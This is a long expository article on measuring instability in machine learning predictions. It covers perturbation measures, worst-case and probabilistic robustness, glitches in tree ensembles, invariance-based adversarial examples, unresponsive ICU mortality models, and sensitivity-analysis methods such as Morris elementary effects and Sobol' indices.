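# Finding unstable predictions: sensitivity analysis, stress testing and adversarial search on machine learning models

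## Response surfaces, decision boundaries and three ways to measure instability

A trained machine learning model that makes predictions is a mathematical function that takes a list of inputs and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the score for a possible image label. People usually judge such a model by how often it is right on examples kept out of training. Stability is a separate property that describes how much the output changes when the inputs change slightly. A model can be right nearly all the time and still return 0.1 for one loan application and 0.9 for another that differs from it by a few dollars. Statisticians, engineers and security researchers have each developed ways of looking for such unstable predictions, and their methods do not all measure the same thing.

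### The surface and the boundary

A model takes inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ and returns an output $f(x)$. Its response surface is the output as a function of all the inputs. With two inputs, we can draw this surface as a landscape, with the inputs as map coordinates and the output as height. We can't draw it with 23 inputs, but the picture is still useful.

The term "response surface" comes from experimental design. In 1951 the statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson introduced a method for finding the best settings of a process. An experimenter runs a planned sequence of trials, fits a second-degree polynomial to the results and looks for the optimum on the polynomial. The fitted surface approximates a physical response that is expensive to observe. Anyone with access to a machine learning model can compute $f(x)$ exactly at any point, so they don't need an approximation,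 but there are far too many points to try them all.

Most uses of a model also need a decision. A lender picks a threshold $t$ and refuses the applicant if $f(x) > t$. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write this with $t = 1/2$ as $F(x) = \mathbf{1}[f(x) > 1/2]$, which equals 1 when the score exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which $F$ changes value. On a smooth surface it is the contour line at height $t$. With $t = 1/2$, a score can rise from 0.6 to 0.95 without changing the decision, while a rise from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses it.

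Here $f$ stays fixed and only $x$ changes, so a swing is a change in $f(x)$ as $x$ moves across one surface. Retraining the model replaces the whole surface, and the same applicant may then get a new score with no change in her data. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, describe training as a separate function that takes a data set and a configuration of settings and returns a model. The later discussion of stress tests covers differences between retrained models.

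### What counts as a small change

A perturbation $\delta$ turns the input $x$ into $x + \delta$. Any claim about instability needs a set $\Delta$ of permitted perturbations and a measure of their size. Three measures are common: the largest change to any single feature, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the number of features that change.

A model receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If none is above 253, adding 2 to every number gives a largest single change of 2, a Euclidean length of about 776 and a count of 150,528 changed numbers. Changing just one number by 200 gives a largest change of 200, a length of 200 and a count of 1. The second perturbation is a hundred times bigger than the first by largest change and about a quarter of its size by Euclidean length. Still, every number is the same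 kind of quantity on the same scale, so adding up the changes makes some sense, and a person can look at the two pictures and see whether they differ.

The size of a perturbation to a row in a table depends on how its fields are scaled. Hall (2019), a notebook of code and results, uses the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. One customer is two months behind with her repayments, and her latest payment was 1,326 Taiwan dollars. Increasing that payment by 200 dollars is a perturbation of length 200, while changing her repayment status to one month behind is a perturbation of length 1. Dividing each field by its standard deviation, a common fix, reverses the order, with the payment changing by 0.012 and the repayment status by 0.89. The notebook's model is far more sensitive to repayment status. Its average predicted probability of default is 0.26 when every test customer is set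 to one month late and 0.56 when every test customer is set to two months late. Whether this is a large response to a small change depends on whether a month's delay is small, which we can't determine from a distance formula.

Kireev and colleagues make the same point with a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. They think it doesn't matter whether a change from 200 to 201 dollars, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, since a fraudster would happily move to 2,000 dollars if the payment went through. They propose measuring a perturbation by what it costs the person who makes it, so raising a field may cost more than lowering it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) instead weights the change in each field by how likely an expert is to check that field. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for models of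 tabular data, keeps to Euclidean length on the grounds that nobody had compared the alternatives with each other or with human judgment. That is a fair reason for a benchmark to be conservative, but it isn't evidence that Euclidean length is right.

The set of permitted inputs needs to be defined as carefully as the measure of instability. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) lists the restrictions that a realistic table row must satisfy: which fields can change, the bounds of each field, whether it holds a continuous number, a whole number or a category, and how fields relate to one another. Images need few restrictions beyond keeping pixel values between 0 and 255. In the credit example, a search that ignores these restrictions will return customers who could not exist.

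### What test accuracy leaves open

Test accuracy estimates an average, which Scholbeck and colleagues write as $\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)]$. Here $y$ is the true outcome, $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the average is over the distribution that produced the data. Regions of the surface where data are rare contribute almost nothing to this average.

Suppose that one applicant in 100,000 falls in a strip of the input space where all of a model's predictions are wrong. These errors lower the model's accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point, and a test set of 9,054 customers, the size that Hall used, has about a 9 per cent chance of including even one such applicant. Yet thousands of ordinary applicants may lie so close to the strip that a small change to one field would move any of them into it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) cites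 a large body of evidence that classifiers with near-optimal average performance remain sensitive to changes too small for a person to notice.

The problem is worse for rows unlike any in the data. As Hall observes, a model returns a prediction for any row in a valid format, even if it learned nothing about such rows in training. His customer records contain no missing values. When he blanked out the latest repayment status for every test customer, the average predicted probability of default was 0.165, the same as for the most favourable status in the data. With this model, deleting the field would therefore make a customer who is two months late look like a good risk. Accuracy on the original test set could not have revealed this, because none of its rows had a missing value.

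### Three quantities at one input

Once the analyst has fixed an input $x$, a set $\Delta$ of permitted perturbations and a probability distribution $r$ over $\Delta$, there are three natural ways to measure instability.

$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\,|f(x+\delta) - f(x)|$$

$$P(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim r}\,[F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)]$$

$$M(x) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\,|f(x+\delta) - f(x)|$$

The average change $A$ is how far the score moves on average under a random perturbation. The flip probability $P$ is how often such a perturbation reverses the decision. The largest change $M$ is how far the score can move if someone chooses the perturbation deliberately, and it does not depend on $r$. Robey and colleagues define the same three measures in terms of prediction error.

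An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. The decision threshold is 0.5, and there are 10,000 equally likely permitted perturbations. The first applicant has a score of 0.42. Of the perturbations, 9,990 move this score by 0.01 and the other ten raise it to 0.90. The second applicant has a score of 0.49, which half of the perturbations raise by 0.02 and half lower by 0.02.

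| | Applicant one | Applicant two |
|---|---|---|
| Average change $A$ | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Flip probability $P$ | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Largest change $M$ | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Applicant two has the less stable prediction by the first two rows because applicant two is a borderline case. Any model with a threshold has borderline cases, and nothing is wrong with the surface around this one. The swing is next to applicant one, and a thousand random draws would have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

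Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, divides worst-case analysis into three questions: whether any perturbation in the permitted set changes the prediction, how large the set can grow before one does, and which perturbation does the most damage. The second question leads to the adversarial distance, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares that distance with the radius at which random perturbations begin to change the label. The two can be far apart. If the boundary is flat, only the part of a random step that points straight at it brings the input closer. In $d$ dimensions, that part is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the step's length. For the image above, the fraction is 1/388, so a random step must be hundreds of times longer than one aimed straight at the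 boundary to cross it.

$A$ cannot exceed $M$, and if $M$ is smaller than the gap between the score and the threshold, $P$ is zero. A small $P$, however, puts no limit on $M$. Experiments with trained models show a similar asymmetry. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers on seven data sets. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from the worst perturbations that a search can find, usually improved both worst-case robustness and the probability of a correct prediction under random perturbation, but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Methods aimed only at that probability kept more of the accuracy but lost worst-case robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which training with random perturbations raised the probability but left worst-case robustness near zero.

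(A detail of definition matters when reading such results. Zhang and colleagues count a perturbed prediction as good if it matches the true label, whereas Zhao counts it as good if it matches the original prediction. A model that is steadily wrong fails by the first definition and passes by the second.)

Zhao argues that the worst case is the right measure for security, where an attacker chooses the input, and that a probability is more useful elsewhere because most applications can tolerate a small risk. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) makes a similar argument and adds that many individually unlikely failures can carry the same total risk as one likely failure. This is persuasive for sensor noise. But $A$ and $P$ are only as good as the distribution $r$, which someone has to supply, and a loan applicant does not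 choose what to put on a form at random.

### Hall and Burt's grouping, and the credit-default search

In *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, data scientist Patrick Hall and lawyer Andrew Burt (2019) list four ways to find faults in a model: sensitivity analysis, the study of its errors, comparison with a simpler trusted model, and security audits. Sensitivity analysis means simulating data of interest and seeing what the model predicts. Hall and Burt include three structured techniques: plots of the output as one or two inputs vary (partial dependence plots are the best known), random attacks, which feed the model large volumes of random data, and adversarial example searches. Unlike the study of errors, these techniques do not require the true outcome, so they work on simulated rows. For the same reason, they can show that a prediction changed but cannot show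 by themselves that the change was wrong.

They use "adversarial example" more loosely than usual, to mean any row that produces a "strange or striking" response, whether or not it is close to a real row. This matters for their main illustration, a search on a credit-default model. They report that the search shows that low values of the two most recent payments result in strikingly high probabilities of default.

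In the notebook, Hall trained a tree ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on 20,946 of the Taiwanese customers, with 23 inputs each. On the remaining 9,054, it scored a randomly chosen defaulter higher than a randomly chosen non-defaulter about 78 per cent of the time. For the search, he took the 24-year-old customer described above, whose predicted probability of default was 0.595, and varied four fields (two of her repayment statuses and her two latest payments). Ten values for each field made 10,000 combinations, with predictions from 0.027 to 0.609.

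Her prediction was already within 0.015 of the highest the search found. Nearly all the movement was downward, and the lowest predictions came from rows with a latest payment of over 500,000 dollars on a credit limit of 40,000. Hall says such large payments are unrealistic.

The claim about low payments needs more qualification than the article gives it. For each pair of payment amounts, the plot behind it shows the maximum prediction over all values of the two repayment statuses, so the high probabilities at low payments are for a customer who also has the worst repayment record the search could produce. Hall had also constrained the model so that its predictions could never rise as payments rose. The peak therefore had to be at the low end, and the data could affect only its height. The grid was also coarse. After zero, the next value for the latest payment was about 105,700 dollars, although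 three quarters of the customers had paid about 5,000 or less, so "low" here means a payment of zero.

For the random attack in the same notebook, Hall scored a million random rows, but the code resets the random number generator before it fills each column, so every field in a row sits at the same fraction of its range. An older customer, for example, also has a high credit limit, high bills and a long delay on every repayment. Apart from blanks, the million rows all lie on a single line through 23-dimensional space.

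The grouping is still reasonable, and the search did map how one customer's prediction responds to very large changes. A narrower question is whether low payments alone produce a high probability of default for her. This is easy to test by holding both repayment statuses at their real values and varying the two payments in small steps between zero and her credit limit.

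## When a large change in prediction is a fault

Suppose that this finer test turned up a jump, and that the customer's predicted probability of default fell from 0.6 to 0.3 when her latest payment rose by ten dollars. It would be tempting to call the model defective on the spot. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The two inputs differ only slightly.
2. The model's predictions for them differ greatly.
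3. Inputs that differ only slightly should get similar predictions.
4. So at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

Anyone with access to the model can confirm that the predictions differ. Whether the inputs differ "only slightly" depends on how we choose to measure the difference. The weakest part of the case for calling the change a fault is the assumption that similar inputs should get similar predictions. Running the model cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the correct answers.

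### The admission cut-off

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, consider a model that screens applications to a graduate programme. If the programme accepts only students above a certain grade, two students on either side of the cut-off can have almost the same grade and get opposite decisions. This happens with any model that accepts some grades and rejects others, because if a grade changes from a rejected value to an accepted one in steps of 0.01, the decision has to change at some step. If similar students always had to get the same decision, the only acceptable models would be those that accept everyone or reject everyone.

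One reply is to apply the assumption only to the score, not to the decision. A score can rise smoothly through the threshold, so that grades of 8.64 and 8.66 get scores of 0.49 and 0.51. This is often a reasonable requirement, but the true probability can itself jump. If a government scheme took over the repayments of everyone who earned less than 20,000 dollars a year, the true probability of default would jump at 20,000 dollars, and a model that smoothed out the jump would be wrong for people earning slightly less or slightly more than that.

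Now suppose that the model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 and accepts one with 8.65, all else being equal. No cut-off produces this pattern. To call it a fault, we need only assume that the correct decision changes at most once between 8.6 and 8.7. The model's decision changes twice, so it must be wrong for at least one of the three students, though we can't tell which from this pattern alone.

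This assumption is much weaker than the original one, since it allows for cut-offs, but it can still be false. The risk of death is high at a body temperature of 33 °C, low at 37 °C and high again at 41 °C, so a mortality model's predictions should fall and then rise over that range. The assumption is safe only over a range too narrow for the true relationship to change direction, and how narrow depends on the quantity.

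### What makes a glitch

Chandra and colleagues call the pattern a glitch. Take three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that are identical except in one feature $i$, which increases from each to the next. They form an $\alpha$-glitch if $f(x)$ is below both of the outer outputs (a "canyon") or above both (a "hill"), and

$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{x_i^+ - x_i^-} \ge \alpha .$$

The magnitude of the glitch is the largest $\alpha$ for which this holds, which is the left-hand side. The formula takes the smaller of the two jumps, so an ordinary cut-off with a tiny recovery after a large drop has a small magnitude.

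Glitches are easy to confuse with three related properties. A model is non-robust at an input if some small perturbation changes its decision. It is non-monotonic in a feature if its output sometimes rises and sometimes falls as that feature increases. The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures the steepest change anywhere on the response surface. Four invented admission scores, for grades from 0 to 10, show how these properties differ.

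| Score as the grade increases | Monotonic? | $L$ | Largest glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 8.65 | Yes | Infinite | None |
| Climbs from 0 to 1 between 8.6 and 8.65, then stays at 1 | Yes | 20 | None |
| Climbs from 0 to 1 between 0 and 5, then falls to 0 at 10 | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Climbs from 0 to 1 between 8.6 and 8.65, then falls to 0 at 8.7 | No | 20 | 10 |

The largest glitch in both non-monotonic rows is exactly half of $L$, and Chandra and colleagues prove that it cannot be larger. Let $d$ be the distance from $x^-$ to $x^+$, and let $x$ lie a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along. The output can change by at most $L\lambda d$ between $x^-$ and $x$, and by at most $L(1-\lambda)d$ between $x$ and $x^+$. The smaller of these limits is greatest when $x$ is in the middle, where both equal $Ld/2$. Dividing by $d$ gives $L/2$.

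A small $L$ therefore guarantees that every glitch is small. The converse is false, because a surface with no glitches can be arbitrarily steep. Chandra and colleagues give the example of $e^x$, which has no glitches because it always rises, but gets steeper without limit, so no finite $L$ exists. The bound is also not useful for tree ensembles. Their response surfaces are made of flat steps, so $L$ is infinite unless the output is constant, and finding their glitches takes a dedicated search.

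The definition puts no upper limit on the distance between the outer inputs. If the predicted risk of death is 0.6 at 33 °C, 0.1 at 37 °C and 0.6 at 41 °C, the three temperatures form a glitch of magnitude 0.5/8, or about 0.06 per degree. The threshold $\alpha$ therefore has to separate faults from ordinary curves, and the right value depends on the units. Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every published model they examined, but where their search used a threshold, it was 0.001 with every numerical feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. At that threshold, a dip of a thousandth across the whole range of a feature counts as a glitch if the decision changes and changes back. Their result is good evidence that these models are non-monotonic around their decision boundaries, but weaker evidence that large swings over short distances are common.

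### Checking violations against the training labels

Chandra and colleagues tried to find out how many robustness violations are just ordinary boundaries, using a classifier of 60 trees that other researchers had trained on the benchmark data set ijcnn1. They drew 2,200 test points at random and used an existing verification tool to look for a violation around each one, meaning a second input within a distance of 0.004 that gets a different prediction. The tool found 258 violations.

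They then looked at the training examples within the same distance of each test point. They called a violation anticipated if two of these examples had different labels, since the data change class there. They called it unanticipated if there were at least two examples and all had the same label, and inconclusive if there were fewer than two. Thirty-five violations were anticipated, 137 were unanticipated and 86 were inconclusive.

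Chandra and colleagues conclude that a list of robustness violations could contain many false alarms. The problem looks modest on this model, where only about one violation in seven was anticipated. Some of their other models, such as these four, support the conclusion better.

| Model | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, trained for robustness | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
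| ijcnn1, trained for robustness | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| Web spam, trained for robustness | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 |
| Web spam, ordinary training | 10 | 96 | 19 | 72 |

Across the ten models checked this way, about 80 per cent of 5,440 violations were anticipated, although two models of the same data supplied more than half of the total. The share ranges from none to all, so nobody can guess it for a new model without checking. The web spam model trained for robustness has far more violations than the ordinary one but no glitches, while the ordinary one has 72. An auditor who counted violations would therefore prefer a different model from one who counted glitches.

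The labels aren't enough to determine whether a particular violation is a fault. Two nearby training examples with different labels show that the class changes somewhere close by, but the model's boundary may still be in the wrong place. One of the labels may also be wrong, a possibility that Chandra and colleagues exclude by assuming that the training data contain no outliers. Two nearby examples with the same label don't rule out a real boundary, since both may lie on the same side of it. Some glitches also match the training data. In one of Chandra and colleagues' plots, the prediction goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 as a feature increases, and the labels of nearby training examples follow much the same pattern. There are fewer glitches than violations, but nobody has measured what share of the glitches are real errors.

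Outside knowledge can do more than labels here. Chandra and colleagues trained another tree ensemble to estimate the likelihood that a breast lump is malignant from measurements of its cells. One input, the mean concave points, roughly measures how many dents there are in the cell outlines, and more dents usually mean a higher likelihood of cancer. For one setting of the other 21 inputs, the model behaved like this:

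| Mean concave points | Predicted likelihood of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 0.80 |
| 0.0526 | 0.29 |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 |

The formula above gives a magnitude of about 130. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. The argument needs to assume that the true likelihood of cancer does not fall by half and recover within so small a range, and the oncologists' judgment supports that assumption. For ijcnn1, Chandra and colleagues could rely only on the labels.

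### Models that fail to react

A model can be wrong because its prediction stays the same when the correct answer changes, and a search for large changes in prediction will never find that error. For example, about 13 per cent of the patients in a well-known set of intensive care records died in hospital. A model that gave every patient a 13 per cent risk of death would be useless, even though it would have no glitches, no robustness violations and a Lipschitz constant of zero.

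Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define both faults by comparison with an oracle, a source of correct labels such as a careful human. The familiar kind of adversarial example changes the model's label but not the oracle's, while an invariance-based adversarial example does the reverse.

To find examples of this second fault, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. The network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and predicts from only the first 1,000, one for each class. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looks like the second image, but the network gives it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. They could pair almost any image content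 with any prediction this way. The network's accuracy was close to that of standard classifiers, so an ordinary test did not reveal the problem. A search on a standard network, ResNet-152, produced nearly the same effect.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame cross-entropy, the usual training penalty. Once a few features are enough to predict the training labels, this penalty does not push the network to use the others. In a toy task, the data lie on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network has to identify which sphere each point is on. It learned to do this with 100 per cent accuracy, yet any point could be moved from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

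These experiments did not limit the size of the changes to the input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the same fault occurs even when changes stay within the small limits that robustness tests use. In one example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing 20 pixels made human readers see a 5 instead of a 3, but models trained to ignore such changes still predicted 3.

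Tramèr and colleagues' automated method takes a digit, finds the closest training image of a different digit (after small shifts and rotations), and moves the original towards it. They also made some examples by hand. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), people gave a new label to 37 per cent of the automated examples and 88 per cent of the handmade ones. The researchers then tested these images on a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer for 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The model agreed with the human labels on 60 per cent of the automated examples and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The guarantee was sound, but it also covered images whose correct label had changed, and for those images it guaranteed a wrong answer.

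A smaller limit would not fully solve this. For each image there is a smallest change that gives it a new correct label, but there are usually larger changes, such as a different background, that leave the label the same. A model trained to be stable only up to that smallest distance can still wrongly change its prediction on the larger harmless changes, while one trained to be stable beyond it will miss some real changes of label. A distance measure that always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would solve the problem, but anyone who had one could classify every new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task.

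In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, models with more robustness training disagreed with people more often on the altered digits. Jacobsen (2019) likewise reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that models trained for such robustness were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended models. The evidence from these digits is strong but narrow. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand sizeable perturbations, and they expected other tasks to show the same trade-off once stronger models existed.

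In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that use 48 hours of intensive care measurements to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They took the records of a few survivors with healthy readings and changed vital signs such as blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate to dangerous values. This produced 177,507 artificial patients, all within the range of values seen in the real data. They report that the models failed to recognise 66 per cent of the injuries in these patients.

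The results varied widely by model and test. The figures below are the percentages of dangerous cases that each model recognised.

| Model | One abnormal sign | Several abnormal signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7 | 6.2 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 37.8 | 45.7 |
| LSTM with a separate channel for each sign | 22.4 | 69.3 |

On 12 further cases, in which the patient got steadily worse over the 48 hours, the three models recognised 44 per cent on average.

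These percentages depend on rough labels. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the artificial patients. Pias and colleagues inferred the other labels from published healthy ranges, so a patient with one persistently abnormal reading counts as a death, although such a patient may well survive. The more convincing results need only the assumption that a sicker patient should not get a lower risk. The logistic regression gave every patient with six dangerously high vital signs a lower risk than the healthy record the patient was made from. In another test, the network with separate channels gave a patient with a moderate brain injury a risk of 0.58, but a risk of 0.01 when the movement score was worse and everything else was the same. A search for large changes in prediction could have found this change in the wrong direction, but it would have missed the same network's flat response to abnormal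 blood glucose.

The logistic regression also shows that a model without glitches can still be a poor one. It is monotonic in each of its inputs, so it cannot have a glitch. For the same reason, it cannot assign a high risk to both very low and very high values of the same measurement, and Pias and colleagues found that it detected danger at only one end of each vital sign's range. They warn that lowering a model's Lipschitz constant could make the model even less responsive to changes in a patient's condition. The constant limits how fast the output can change, so lowering it restricts warranted alarms as well as glitches.

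### Swings at unrealistic inputs

The argument at the start of this section has another gap, because a prediction may be wrong only for an input that the model will never receive. Researchers often discuss this in terms of the data manifold, the set of inputs that the process behind the data can produce. Most random grids of pixels are not photographs of anything, so they lie off the manifold of photographs.

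For photographs, nobody can say exactly where the manifold ends. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by using artificial images of curves, which the model had to classify by whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns a list of numbers into a curve and the curve into an image, and a program computes the correct label. A search can therefore change either the pixels of the image or the numbers behind the curve. If it changes the numbers, every image it tries shows a genuine curve, and the program recomputes the correct label each time.

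They trained a network on 66 million of these images, and it reached 98.75 per cent accuracy. A search over pixels, with changes too small to notice easily, cut this to 12.86 per cent. A search over the numbers behind the curves cut it only to 94.8 per cent, even at the most damaging of the nine search sizes they tried. The gap is very large, though the two searches measure size in different spaces, so this isn't a comparison of equal perturbations. Kindermans and Staats put the reduction in adversarial errors at about 90 per cent.

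The errors that remained were mostly on hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from one with a different correct label, and the curves that fooled the network tended to be close to one. People often find it hard to see whether these curves cross. The title calls these errors excusable, which seems fair. By contrast, the pixel search could fool the network on almost any curve, even when the correct label was obvious.

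They also tried enlarging the manifold by adding random noise to the training images. Accuracy under the same pixel search was then 92.84 per cent. One reading of these results is that the network had never learned how to handle images that are not quite curves. The researchers do not expect noise training to work as well on photographs, where others had earlier gained much less from it. Larger images need more data to fill in the space around the manifold, and real photographs often have no single correct label.

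Large changes in prediction off the manifold still matter if someone can choose the input. The altered images looked almost unchanged to a person, and anyone who can edit an image file can make one. An attacker can use such an image even though no camera would produce it.

Rows that could not describe a real person can also matter when there is no attacker, because ordinary mistakes can produce them. Clerks enter amounts in the wrong units and leave fields blank, and such errors were enough to make Hall's credit model predict wrongly.

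A test case can also be unusual without being impossible. Pias and colleagues measured how far their artificial patients were from the training data with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of values has to shift to match another. The distance was 33.4 for patients with several abnormal signs and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. But people do arrive in intensive care with several dangerous readings at once, and a warning is most useful for those patients. Some of the other test cases deserve less weight. For a model of breast cancer survival, the artificial tumours ranged up to 986 millimetres, nearly a metre, because the original data contained that value.

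The breast cancer glitch is a harder case. It comes from a row of measurements that no patient could have. The standard error for the cell radius is −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. The "worst" cell area, which in this data set means the average of the three largest, is 654, lower than the average over all the cells, 699.

The model may still be at fault. A tree ensemble only checks whether each input is above or below certain thresholds, so it treats −0.6 the same as every other value below its lowest threshold for that input. The search returned one row from a box of rows with identical predictions, and that box may also contain the measurements of a possible patient. An analyst can find out by replacing the impossible values with consistent ones on the same side of every threshold and checking the three predictions again. If no consistent row produces the glitch, a simple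 check that rejects impossible measurements would keep it from affecting anyone.

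## Sensitivity analysis by simulation

Replacing the impossible measurements in one row and running the model again is a small sensitivity analysis. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among the sources of uncertainty in its inputs. Most of the methods come from engineering and environmental science, where the model is often a slow simulator of a physical system, so researchers focus heavily on the number of runs a method needs. A credit model can score thousands of rows in a second, so the number of runs matters less than whether the method would reveal a swing in the model's output.

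We can check the methods by hand on a small function, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. The output has mean 0 and variance 1/9. Raising $x_1$ raises the output when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it when $x_2$ is negative, and the same is true with the inputs swapped. Both inputs therefore matter, but the direction of each one's effect depends on the other.

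### One input at a time

The simplest method starts from a baseline row. The analyst changes one input, runs the model, and resets that input before changing the next. With $m$ inputs and one change to each, this takes $m+1$ runs, including the baseline, and gives one difference in prediction per input.

If an analyst changes one input of $x_1 x_2$ at a time from a baseline of (0, 0), the output stays at 0 and neither input appears to matter. From a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), raising $x_1$ to 1 raises the output from 0.25 to 0.5, so $x_1$ appears to have a positive effect. Either conclusion can be false away from its baseline.

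The problem gets worse with more inputs. Suppose there are ten, each scaled from −1 to 1, with the baseline at the centre. Every row that differs from the baseline in only one input lies within a distance of 1 of the centre, and a ball of that radius fills only 0.25 per cent of the ten-dimensional cube. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* bases its case against the method on this kind of geometry, and Saltelli puts the share of combinations left unexplored at 99.75 per cent. The percentage shouldn't be taken too literally, because no finite set of runs fills a volume, but the analyst never tries a row in which several inputs are unusual together.

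A partial derivative is the same calculation with a vanishingly small step. Finite differences again need $m+1$ runs, though for a neural network standard software computes all the derivatives in one backward pass. The derivative of $x_1 x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is zero at the centre. Averaging over many random points turns this local measure into a global one, but the average of $x_2$ is also zero, so analysts average the square:

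$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\nu_1$ is 1/3. With finite differences at $r$ points, the cost is $r(m+1)$ runs.

This method cannot detect instability in tree ensembles. A tree ensemble's prediction is constant between jumps, so the derivative there is zero, and $\nu_i$ is zero for every input even when the ensemble is very unstable. To detect a jump, the change in the input has to be large enough to cross it.

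### Morris's elementary effects

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a design with larger steps in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. The analyst divides the range of each input into a few levels and picks a random starting row on this grid. She then changes the inputs one after another by a fixed step $\Delta$, without putting the earlier ones back, and runs the model after each change. One such path takes $m+1$ runs and gives one elementary effect for each input:

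$$EE_i = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_m) - f(x)}{\Delta}$$

With $r$ random paths, the method needs $r(m+1)$ runs. For each input, the analyst computes the mean of the effects, $\mu$, the mean of their absolute values, $\mu^*$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$. *The Uranie platform* (2018), which describes a software package, warns that effects of opposite sign can cancel, giving an important input a low $\mu$. This happens in the example, where each effect of $x_1$ equals the value of $x_2$ when $x_1$ changes. If $x_2$ is spread evenly across its range, $\mu$ is 0, $\mu^*$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.58.

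*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) describes how Morris's method sorts inputs into those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects, and those with large effects that are non-linear or depend on other inputs. Both inputs of $x_1 x_2$ correctly fall into the last group, but an analyst cannot tell from a large $\sigma$ alone whether the cause is a curve, an interaction or a jump.

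A large step can hide a jump completely. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 0.5 when an input that runs from 0 to 1 passes 0.5. A common Morris design uses the levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with a step of 2/3. Every step then crosses the jump, so every elementary effect is 0.75 and $\sigma$ is 0, as it would be for a straight line. With a step of 0.01, about one effect in a hundred is 50, the rest are 0, and $\sigma$ is about 5. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues say in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* that analysts generally overlook the choice of step size, although it can affect the results profoundly. To find swings, it therefore helps to repeat the analysis with several step sizes and look at the largest effects as well as the averages.

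*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applies Morris's method to Pulse, a simulator of human physiology. As a cross-check, it trains a tree-based model on the results and applies SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. The two analyses largely agree on the three most important inputs. This agreement is only modest support for the Morris results, because both analyses use the same simulator runs. If no Morris path crossed a region where the simulator's output jumps, the tree model could not have learned about the jump either.

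### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs at once. It rests on splitting the function into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair and so on:

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

If the inputs are independent and every term after the constant averages zero over each of its inputs, there is only one way to do this, and the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' used this decomposition to define the indices that now carry his name. Writing $Y$ for the output and $X_{\sim i}$ for all the inputs except $X_i$, the first-order index and the total index are

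$$S_i = \frac{V[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_i)]}{V(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{V(Y)} .$$

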